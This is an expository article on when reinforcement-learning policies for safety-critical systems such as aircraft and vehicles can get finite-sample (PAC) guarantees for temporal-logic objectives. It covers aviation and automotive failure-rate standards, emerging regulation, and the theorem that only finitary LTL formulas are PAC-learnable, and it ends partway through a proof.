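# Guarantees for learned policies in safety-critical systems, and objectives that admit no finite-sample guarantee

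## Policies, environments and what a learning guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to control a system by trying actions and observing the results. It learns a policy, which is a rule that chooses the next action from the system's current state or from the whole history so far. Proposed uses include traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a poor policy can injure people in all of them. Before anyone deploys such a policy, someone therefore has to state how often it will fail and justify that figure.

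A guarantee for a learned policy is usually based on a finite number of trials. How much those trials can establish depends on what the policy is supposed to achieve. For some ordinary goals, such as "never crash" or "get there eventually", and without some prior knowledge of the environment, no number of trials fixed in advance can guarantee a policy close to the best one.

### The environment and the policy

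The usual model of a system and its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$ and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025), a robot's state holds the positions and velocities of its joints and body parts, and an action may be a set of torques. These quantities are continuous, but the exact results on guarantees mostly assume finitely many states.

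Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give an example with four states and two actions in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. From the start, action $a_1$ leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end the other half. Action $a_2$ always leads to a waiting state. From there, either action reaches the goal with a small probability $p$ and otherwise the system stays in the waiting state.

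A run is a complete history of the system, written as an infinite sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of states and actions. Real machines eventually stop, but treating runs as infinite avoids having to pick a cut-off. The probability of any finite opening stretch of a run is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the MDP's probability for each transition. These probabilities determine the probability of events that concern the whole run, such as eventually reaching the goal. Under $a_1$ that probability is 1/2. Under $a_2$ it is 1 for every $p$ above zero, because the chance of still waiting after $k$ tries is $(1-p)^k$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. The wait can still be long, averaging a million tries if $p$ is one in a million.

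A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also depend on everything that came before. Either kind can choose actions at random. Some tasks require history, such as when a robot must go down a corridor to a target and then come back. Halfway along the corridor, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already visited the target, which can't be determined from its position alone. For objectives written in the temporal logic described below, a finite amount of memory is enough, as Bozkurt and colleagues note. In practice, one adds a small automaton to the state to track progress through the task, then learns a memoryless policy on the enlarged state.

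### What the learner can try

Standard algorithms can compute the best policy when $P$ is known, but in reinforcement learning it is not. The learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state, and it has sampling access, which means it can take actions and observe the resulting states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this access as two operations. A reset returns the system to its starting state. A step takes an action, draws the next state according to $P$ and shows it to the learner. These operations may run on a simulator or on the physical machine.

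A learner that repeated $a_1$ from the start of the small example would find that the action reaches the goal about half the time. This estimate improves with more samples but never becomes exact, and the learner cannot tell whether a transition it has not yet observed is possible.

Theorists also study a stronger kind of access, the generative model, which lets the learner choose any state and action and sample a next state. The difference matters most for rare situations. To learn how an aircraft responds in an unusual attitude, a learner with resets and steps must first get the aircraft into that attitude, whereas a learner with a generative model can sample from it directly. This may be possible in a good simulator but not in a real aircraft. In the proofs of *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) treat the learner with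 resets and steps as a special case of the learner with a generative model, so their impossibility results for the generative model also apply to resets and steps.

### Writing the objective down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences. Computer scientists first used it to specify how programs and other systems ought to behave over time. A formula starts from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as "the pole is up". A labelling function lists which propositions hold in which states. The ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or" combine propositions, and four temporal operators place them in time:

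- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ (next): $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ (always): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ (until): $\varphi$ holds at some point, and $\psi$ holds at every step before that.

"Always" and "eventually" are two sides of one idea, since $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ means the same as "not eventually not $\varphi$".

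Yang and colleagues illustrate the language with standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole hinged on top of it, and the objective is $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, meaning the pole always stays up. In Mountain-Car, the objective is $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, meaning the car eventually reaches the top of a hill. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, the pendulum may start hanging down, which would violate $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ at the first step, so the objective is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, meaning that from some moment on the pendulum stays up forever. The order of the operators matters because a pendulum that kept falling and swinging back up would satisfy $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{up}$ but violate $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$.

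The more common way to set such tasks is with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the learner tries to maximize the total. In *Cart Pole*, from the Gymnasium software library of test environments, the reward is 1 for every step, and the attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps. A policy that balances the pole for 500 steps but would drop it on the next one gets the full score, though it violates $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$. Gymnasium's pendulum task gives a penalty of $\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,\tau^2$ at each step, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity and $\tau$ the torque, and stops after 200 steps. Someone had to choose the weights 0.1 and 0.001, which $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ does not need.

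Researchers turned to temporal logic largely because rewards are hard to design. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that reward design mixes specifying the task with giving hints that help the algorithm learn it. For a warehouse robot that carries boxes, a designer must decide how large a penalty a collision deserves relative to the reward for a delivery, and when to give each one. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the task is $\mathsf{F}\,g \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg o$, which means that the robot must eventually reach the target and never touch an obstacle. Bozkurt and colleagues add that people find it hard to assign meaningful penalties to different harms. Alur and colleagues point out that a logical specification lets someone check the policy against the requirement independently of the training, which may be the most useful point for anyone who has to approve a finished policy.

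Bozkurt and colleagues go further and write that specifying behaviour in LTL inherently prevents mismatches between what people intended and what the policy learns. That seems too strong, because a formula covers only what its propositions describe, and an engineer can forget an obstacle in a labelling function as easily as in a reward. LTL does remove the guesswork of weighing numerical rewards against each other. But rewards derived from a formula are typically sparse, so a learner may explore for a long time before it receives any signal, a problem the same paper tries to reduce.

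### Close to the best, with high probability

A given run either satisfies a formula or violates it. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula, and for an LTL objective this number is the policy's value, written $V^\pi$. In the small example, with the objective $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, the policy that begins with $a_1$ has value 1/2 and the policy that begins with $a_2$ has value 1. The optimal value $V^*$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve in that environment (strictly, the supremum). A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal, or near-optimal, if its value falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$:

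$$V^\pi \ge V^* - \varepsilon.$$

This standard is relative to the best possible policy, so a policy can meet it and still be unsafe. If the best policy keeps an aircraft clear of others with probability 0.9, a 0.05-optimal policy may fail with probability 0.15. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case. In its Zeroconf benchmark, the optimal probability of reaching the target is 0, so a policy that never reaches it counts as optimal.

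No learning algorithm can promise a near-optimal policy every time, because it may draw an unrepresentative batch of samples. The usual guarantee therefore allows for bad luck. It goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to Leslie Valiant's work on classification, which others later adapted to sequential decisions. In words: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm outputs an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy after $N$ samples. As a formula, with $T$ for the sequence of $N$ sampled transitions and $\pi_T$ for the policy that the algorithm produces from it,

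$$\Pr_{T}\!\left(V^{\pi_T} \ge V^* - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm must meet the condition for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that the user picks.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits how much more often the learned policy may fail than the best policy would. The tolerance $\delta$ limits how often training, repeated with new samples, may produce a policy that misses this target. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.99. Then at least 95 per cent of training runs yield a policy that reaches it with probability 0.98 or more. The guarantee does not cover the remaining runs. Their policies may be useless, and the algorithm is not required to flag them.

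For tasks that last a fixed number of steps $H$, Steier gives the worst-case number of training episodes $N$ as proportional to $|S|\,|A|\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies $N$ by a hundred. The same change in $\delta$ increases $N$ far less, because $\delta$ enters through $\log(1/\delta)$, which grows only by half. This difference is awkward for safety work, which usually requires high accuracy. An $\varepsilon$ of one in a million puts a factor of $10^{12}$ into the formula.

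Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, define PAC-learnability as requiring a single function $C$ such that fewer than $C(1/\varepsilon,\, 1/\delta,\, |S|,\, |A|)$ samples are enough in every environment with those states and actions. (Their 2021 definition also required the number of samples to grow no faster than a polynomial, a condition the later definition drops.) The learner knows these four quantities at the outset. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities $P$, because the learner must use it to decide when to stop sampling and does not know $P$. In the small example, a learner needs about $1/p$ tries on average to see the waiting state lead to the goal once, and it cannot work out $1/p$ from knowing that there are four states and two actions.

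A weaker guarantee is asymptotic convergence, which means that the values of an algorithm's successive policies approach the optimum, with probability 1, as training continues indefinitely. It doesn't bound how far a policy is from optimal when someone has to approve it. Palasamudram and colleagues pursue this guarantee because general LTL objectives have no PAC guarantee unless the learner knows something about the environment, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability.

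Discounted reward, the standard objective in reinforcement learning, has PAC guarantees, intuitively because distant steps contribute little to the total. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies a reward that arrives after $i$ steps by $\gamma^i$. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, everything from step $H$ onwards adds at most $r_{\max}\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the total for a whole run is at most 100, and all the steps after the first thousand together add less than 0.005. A learner that does nearly as well as possible over the first thousand steps therefore does nearly as well as possible over the whole run. It can calculate in advance how many steps are enough, because the number depends only on $\gamma$, $r_{\max}$ and the desired accuracy, not on unknown properties of the environment. The objective $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ has no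 such cutoff, because a fall at step one million violates the formula just as a fall at step one does.

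## Stating what the application demands

Safety engineers usually require a system to fail less often than a stated rate, rather than never to fail, and they set a stricter rate when a failure could do more harm. Before such a requirement can be applied to a learned policy, someone must decide what counts as a failure, how often it may happen, over how much operation, and in what conditions. Regulators and standards bodies have already expressed most of these decisions as numbers in aviation and industry, but for automated cars they rely more on comparison with a human driver.

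### Limits on how often a system may fail

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies the failures of a large aeroplane by their consequences. Under its certification rule CS 25.1309, a catastrophic failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane, must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it. EASA's guidance defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of the order of $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. The limits are of the order of $10^{-7}$ for hazardous failures, the next class down, and $10^{-5}$ for major failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same figures.

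The figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The rule-makers then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the rate equally among them. The $10^{-9}$ limit therefore applies to each condition separately, and a learned policy that could cause five of these conditions would have to meet it for each one.

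IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how likely a safety function is to fail. The limit is on failures per hour for a function that acts continuously or frequently, and on the probability of failing when needed for one that acts no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) |
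|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D. The grade depends on how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. At level D the target for random hardware failures is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, and at levels B and C below $10^{-7}$.

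Engineers calculate these rates for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random, but not for software. A software error recurs in every copy whenever the same inputs arise, and there is no accepted way to work out how many errors remain in a program. The standards therefore set how rigorously software must be developed. In aviation, software that could cause a catastrophic failure must meet development assurance level A, and levels B to E apply to milder consequences. A learned policy fits the division between hardware and software badly because, although it is software, its mistakes come from limited sampling and its developers naturally measure them as a rate.

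### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A vehicle must also have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act does not specify a failure rate.

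Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, or roughly $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of driving at 30 miles an hour. That average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a careful and competent driver presumably does better, but the Act does not specify how much better.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is more specific. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation includes a numerical model of a driver to help decide what is preventable. When another car cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. An engineer can compare the model with the automated system in the same cut-in, but the results cover only the scenarios tested. A broader draft regulation on automated driving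 systems, which the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved in January 2026, keeps the competent and careful driver as its standard. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also built around the safety case. It does not set a level of acceptable risk. The developer has to define one, defend it, and track indicators in service that would show if the safety argument no longer held. The standard covers machine learning, so the developer of a learned policy chooses the risk threshold and an assessor has to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

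### Which rules cover policies learned by reinforcement

Aviation authorities have done detailed work on learned components, but most of it leaves reinforcement learning for later. Part of the difficulty is that reinforcement learning gives an assessor more to examine. Aviation Today (2021) quoted early EASA guidance that moved the focus of assurance to the training data and the learning process. EASA said the main challenge was guaranteeing that training on sampled data would carry over to "unseen operational data". An assessor can search a fixed data set for gaps, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, often in a simulator, and the data change as the policy changes. The assessor therefore also has to examine the simulator and how the learner explores.

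Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. The main standard it is preparing is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee described a draft to the FAA in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The committee has deferred reinforcement learning to the second issue. It then expected to publish the first issue in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target of 30 June 2027.

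The first issue also goes no higher than development assurance level C, which corresponds to major failures. The limit for these is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, ten thousand times looser than the limit for catastrophic failures. Existing aviation practice allows a level C component inside a more critical function if an independent component, developed to level A, can prevent the catastrophe by itself. The learned component would then have run-time protection.

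The committee's slides also show that the treatment of learned software is unsettled. According to one slide, a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, like any other software. But the same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model with an acceptable error rate is not correct in the ordinary software sense, so an applicant would need to know which standard the assessor will apply.

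EASA is preparing rules and guidance in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend it to reinforcement learning. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the general framework in the rules for particular parts of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

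EASA (2026) included reinforcement learning in the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, and took comments until 12 August. The draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. An applicant with a learned flight controller therefore has draft guidance, but neither the proposed EASA specifications nor the first issue of the industry standard covers reinforcement learning. The safety target has not changed. In a September paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

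The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count as learned. But the roadmap is a plan of work and contains no criteria for approving such a policy.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the risk that AI elements make the vehicle behave unsafely. Its scope statement refers to AI technology in general and excludes no learning method, so it covers reinforcement learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for fault correction in its tables of software techniques and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

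Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include learned policies, and Article 15 has a provision on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which the Act leaves to their own sectors' laws, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. This obligation led to NPA 2025-07, which EASA presents as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

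Researchers have begun to work on the missing method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a framework for safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without collision. A safety argument needs a top-level claim that can be checked, and "without collision" can't be checked until it specifies a time period.

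### Why the limits are rates over a finite time

In linear temporal logic (LTL) the obvious way to write "without collision" is $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$, which has no end date. Suppose a policy has a constant hazard rate $h$, meaning that in every hour it fails with probability $h$ if it has not failed already. Its probability of getting through $n$ hours is

$$(1-h)^n,$$

which tends to 0 as $n$ grows, for every $h$ above zero. The satisfaction probability of $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ is therefore exactly 0 for a policy with a hazard of $10^{-9}$ per hour. It is also exactly 0 for a policy with a hazard of $10^{-2}$.

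Over a 10-hour mission the two are nothing alike. The policy with a hazard of $10^{-9}$ fails on about one mission in a hundred million, the other on nearly one in ten. Here is the probability of at least one failure for these two policies and one in between:

| Hours of operation | $h = 10^{-9}$ | $h = 10^{-5}$ | $h = 10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.99996 |
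| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.63 | 1 (very nearly) |
| For ever | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that maximizes the probability of $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ ranks all of these policies equally. The problem is worse if lightning, worn parts and other people's mistakes give every available policy some minimum hazard. Then the optimal value $V^*$ is 0 and every policy is optimal, including one that crashes on take-off. An algorithm could output that policy without taking any samples and still satisfy the definition of a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee in that environment.

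The zero probability depends on the hazard persisting. If an aircraft flies for ten hours and then stays parked with its engines off, its hazard drops to zero, and the probability of $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ becomes 0.904 for the worse policy and 0.99999999 for the better one. More generally, for a memoryless policy in a finite Markov decision process (MDP), the value of $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$ is the probability of reaching, without failing first, a set of states in which the policy can never fail. Most machines have no such states while they are working.

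Engineers avoid the problem by stating a rate and applying it to a finite amount of operation. EASA's guidance describes an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years fly 90 million hours in total, so at $10^{-9}$ per hour the expected number of failures is 0.09. Rates are also easy to combine because, as long as failures are rare, the rates of different failure conditions add up. A hundred conditions that are each allowed $10^{-9}$ per hour have a combined rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

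The unit of exposure still matters because real hazards are not constant over time. Suppose a learned policy controls only the landing and causes a catastrophe once in a hundred million landings. On 10-hour flights, that averages $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, which meets the aviation limit. On one-hour flights, the same policy averages $10^{-8}$ per flight hour, ten times the limit.

### The requirement as a mathematical statement

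Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey ways to write such requirements precisely. One of them, signal temporal logic (STL), extends LTL with thresholds on measured quantities and with time intervals. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and time runs in hours, the formula

$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}\,(d \ge d_{\min})$$

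means that the vehicle keeps at least the distance $d_{\min}$ for ten hours. STL also gives each run a number for how comfortably it satisfied the formula or how badly it violated it, so an engineer can tell a near miss from a wide margin.

People easily leave time limits out of a specification. In the survey's example, a robot in an office building must visit two offices infinitely often, keep out of the conference room when it is occupied, and eventually go to the break room. None of these requirements has a deadline, so a robot that first reached the break room after a century could still satisfy them all.

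A formula sorts single runs into good and bad. The safety limit adds how often a bad run may happen, and the operating conditions add where this must hold. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments that the machine might meet within its declared conditions, $H$ the length of a mission in steps, $L$ the highest acceptable probability of failure per mission, and $\pi_T$ the policy learned from the samples $T$. The demand on the learner is then

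$$\Pr_T\!\Big(\Pr\nolimits_{M}^{\pi_T}(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) \le L \ \text{ for every } M \in \mathcal{E}\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For one catastrophic failure condition on a 10-hour flight, $L$ is $10^{-8}$. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, $H$ is 360,000. The set $\mathcal{E}$ is harder to specify. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. The answers describe $\mathcal{E}$ in words, and someone still has to decide which transition probabilities fit that description.

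A vehicle that never leaves its garage meets this demand, so the specification must also state the task, for instance that the vehicle reaches its destination within an hour on at least 99 per cent of trips.

### How a PAC guarantee differs from the demand

A PAC guarantee has the same form as the demand, but it bounds how much worse a policy is than the best policy, while the demand sets a fixed limit. Suppose a vehicle's brakes are so poor that even the best policy has a collision on one trip in a thousand. A policy whose collision rate is within $10^{-8}$ of the best still exceeds a limit of $10^{-8}$ by a factor of a hundred thousand. More training would not bring the rate below the limit, because the poor brakes keep it high under any policy.

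Conversely, a safe policy can be far from optimal. With the combined objective $\mathsf{F}\,g \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg o$ (reach the goal and never touch an obstacle), the vehicle in the garage scores 0, although it never touches an obstacle. This gap arises only because the objective includes the task. If the objective is safety alone over a fixed mission, a policy that meets the limit $L$ is within $L$ of optimal, because no policy can do better than never failing.

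One extra piece of knowledge turns the relative guarantee into an absolute one. If an engineer can show that some policy fails on at most a fraction $\eta$ of missions, the best policy does no worse, and an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy fails on at most $\eta + \varepsilon$ of them. The requirement holds when

$$\eta + \varepsilon \le L.$$

The PAC guarantee does not supply the evidence for $\eta$, which could come from an existing controller with a long service record. $\varepsilon$ also has to be below $L$, and an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ puts a factor of $10^{16}$ into Steier's bound on training episodes.

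The driving standards are closer to PAC, because they are relative as well. If a careful human driver counts as one of the policies available in the MDP, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the human. This assumes that the car's sensors provide all the information the human would have used, which is doubtful. The guarantee is also useful only if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The British average is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, so if the objective counts only fatal crashes, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 on a one-hour trip would allow several thousand times that rate.

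The two statements also differ in the environments they cover. In the definition that Yang and colleagues use, the policy must be near-optimal in the same MDP that supplied the samples, so if the samples came from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator. Suppose that at every step the probability of any next event differs by at most $\beta$ between the simulator and the real world. Over $H$ steps, their failure probabilities can then differ by up to $H\beta$. With 360,000 steps, keeping that difference below $10^{-8}$ requires a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and nobody can check a simulator to that accuracy. The bound is a worst case, and many simulator errors have no effect on safety, but an engineer who wants to rely on that has to show which errors are harmless. Experience gives reason for caution, since Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance outside the training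 conditions among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover every training run, and any run it misses might produce a policy that crashes on every flight. With a $\delta$ of 0.05, the overall chance of failure on a given mission, including the randomness of training, could therefore be 5 per cent, however small $L$ is. The sample bound grows slowly as $\delta$ shrinks. Going from 0.05 to $10^{-9}$ multiplies its $\log(1/\delta)$ term by about seven.

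A small $\delta$ is worth the effort, because every aircraft with the same software has the same policy, so bad luck in training affects the whole fleet. A cracked part in one aircraft still leaves the others able to fly safely. The risk also returns with each update. If a developer retrains on fresh samples and releases fifty versions, each with a $\delta$ of 0.05, there is up to a 92 per cent chance that at least one misses its target.

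## Testing whether the objective can be learned from finitely many samples

Whether a PAC guarantee can exist depends on the objective. An engineer can check this for an LTL formula before taking any samples, because a guarantee is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. This condition holds for "stay safe for ten hours" but not for "always stay safe" or "eventually reach the goal."

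### Placing the formula in a class

In 1987 Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes by how the opening stretches of a run determine whether it satisfies the formula. *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), a version of their paper on LTL that includes the full proofs, is the source of the definitions and examples below. A "check" in the table is any fixed yes-or-no rule for finite stretches of a run.

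| Class | A run satisfies the formula when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | its first $H$ steps pass a check, for some fixed $H$ | $a \wedge \mathsf{X}\,a$ ($a$ holds for two steps) |
| Guarantee | at least one opening stretch passes a check | $\mathsf{F}\,a$ ($a$ happens eventually) |
| Safety | every opening stretch passes a check | $\mathsf{G}\,a$ ($a$ always holds) |
| Obligation | it meets a logical combination of guarantee and safety formulas | $\mathsf{F}\,a \wedge \mathsf{G}\,b$ |
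| Persistence | all but finitely many opening stretches pass a check | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$ (from some moment on, $a$ always holds) |
| Recurrence | infinitely many opening stretches pass a check | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a$ ($a$ happens again and again for ever) |
| Reactivity | it meets a logical combination of recurrence and persistence formulas | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,b$ |

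The classes overlap, so the narrowest class that a formula fits is the one that matters. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. Obligation contains guarantee and safety, persistence and recurrence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains all the other classes.

The control problems described earlier fall into five different classes in the table. Cart-Pole's $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ is a safety formula, Mountain-Car's $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$ is a guarantee formula, and the pendulum's $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$ is a persistence formula. The warehouse robot's $\mathsf{F}\,g \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg o$ is an obligation formula. The formula for the office robot, which must visit two rooms infinitely often, is a recurrence formula.

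For the purpose of learning, only the line between finitary and everything else counts, and two questions are enough to find it:

1. If a run satisfies the formula, does a moment always come when this is certain, whatever happens afterwards?
2. If a run violates the formula, does a moment always come when this is certain, whatever happens afterwards?

A formula is finitary when both answers are yes. With $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal}$, success is certain once a run reaches the goal, but failure never becomes certain because a run that has not reached it might still do so. With $\mathsf{G}\,\textit{safe}$, failure is certain once a run becomes unsafe, but success never becomes certain. For the warehouse robot's formula, both answers are no, because a robot that has made its delivery may still hit an obstacle, and a robot that has hit nothing may never deliver.

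If both answers are yes, there is also a fixed limit $H$ on the wait. Without one, there would be undecided opening stretches of every length. Because each step has only finitely many possible labels, an undecided stretch could then be extended step by step into an infinite run that is never decided, which contradicts the two answers.

The ten-hour requirement $\mathsf{G}_{[0,10]}(d \ge d_{\min})$ is finitary when time is discrete. At ten decisions a second, the first 360,000 steps determine whether it holds. Plain LTL cannot express this concisely, since even "$a$ holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, but the length of the formula does not affect whether the requirement is finitary.

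A formula that contains "eventually" or "always" can still be finitary. For example, $\mathsf{F}\,a \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg a$ contains both, but every run satisfies it, so it is finitary with $H = 0$. A formula that uses only "next" and the ordinary connectives is always finitary. When it is unclear whether a formula is finitary, a program can translate it into an automaton that reads the run one step at a time, and an engineer can look for loops in which the steps read so far don't determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

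Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. Learnable here means that one bound on the number of samples works for every environment and every way of labelling its states.

### Two environments that look the same

The negative half of the theorem rests on a pair of very small environments. Each has a waiting state $g$, a good state $h$ and a bad state $q$, and nothing leads out of $h$ or $q$. From $g$ there are two actions, and each leaves $g$ with probability $p$ and otherwise stays there. The environments differ only in where the actions lead:

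| | Action $a_1$ leaves for | Action $a_2$ leaves for |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | $h$ | $q$ |
| Environment 2 | $q$ | $h$ |

The objective is $\mathsf{F}\,h$. Always picking $a_1$ in environment 1, or $a_2$ in environment 2, reaches $h$ with probability 1, just as repeated tries reached the goal in the earlier four-state example. The optimal value is therefore 1 in both environments, however small $p$ is.

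Now take any policy at all, including one that chooses at random or remembers its whole history. Let $x_k$ be the probability that it picks $a_1$ on its $k$-th try, given that the system is still at $g$. This number is the same in both environments, because the policy has so far seen only $g$ and because its earlier choices had no effect on the chance of leaving. The system leaves on the $k$-th try with probability $p(1-p)^{k-1}$. In environment 1 it then enters $h$ if the policy has just picked $a_1$, and in environment 2 if the policy has just picked $a_2$. The policy's values are therefore

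$$V_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{k-1}x_k, \qquad V_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{k-1}(1-x_k),$$

and their sum is

$$V_1 + V_2 = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{k-1} = 1.$$

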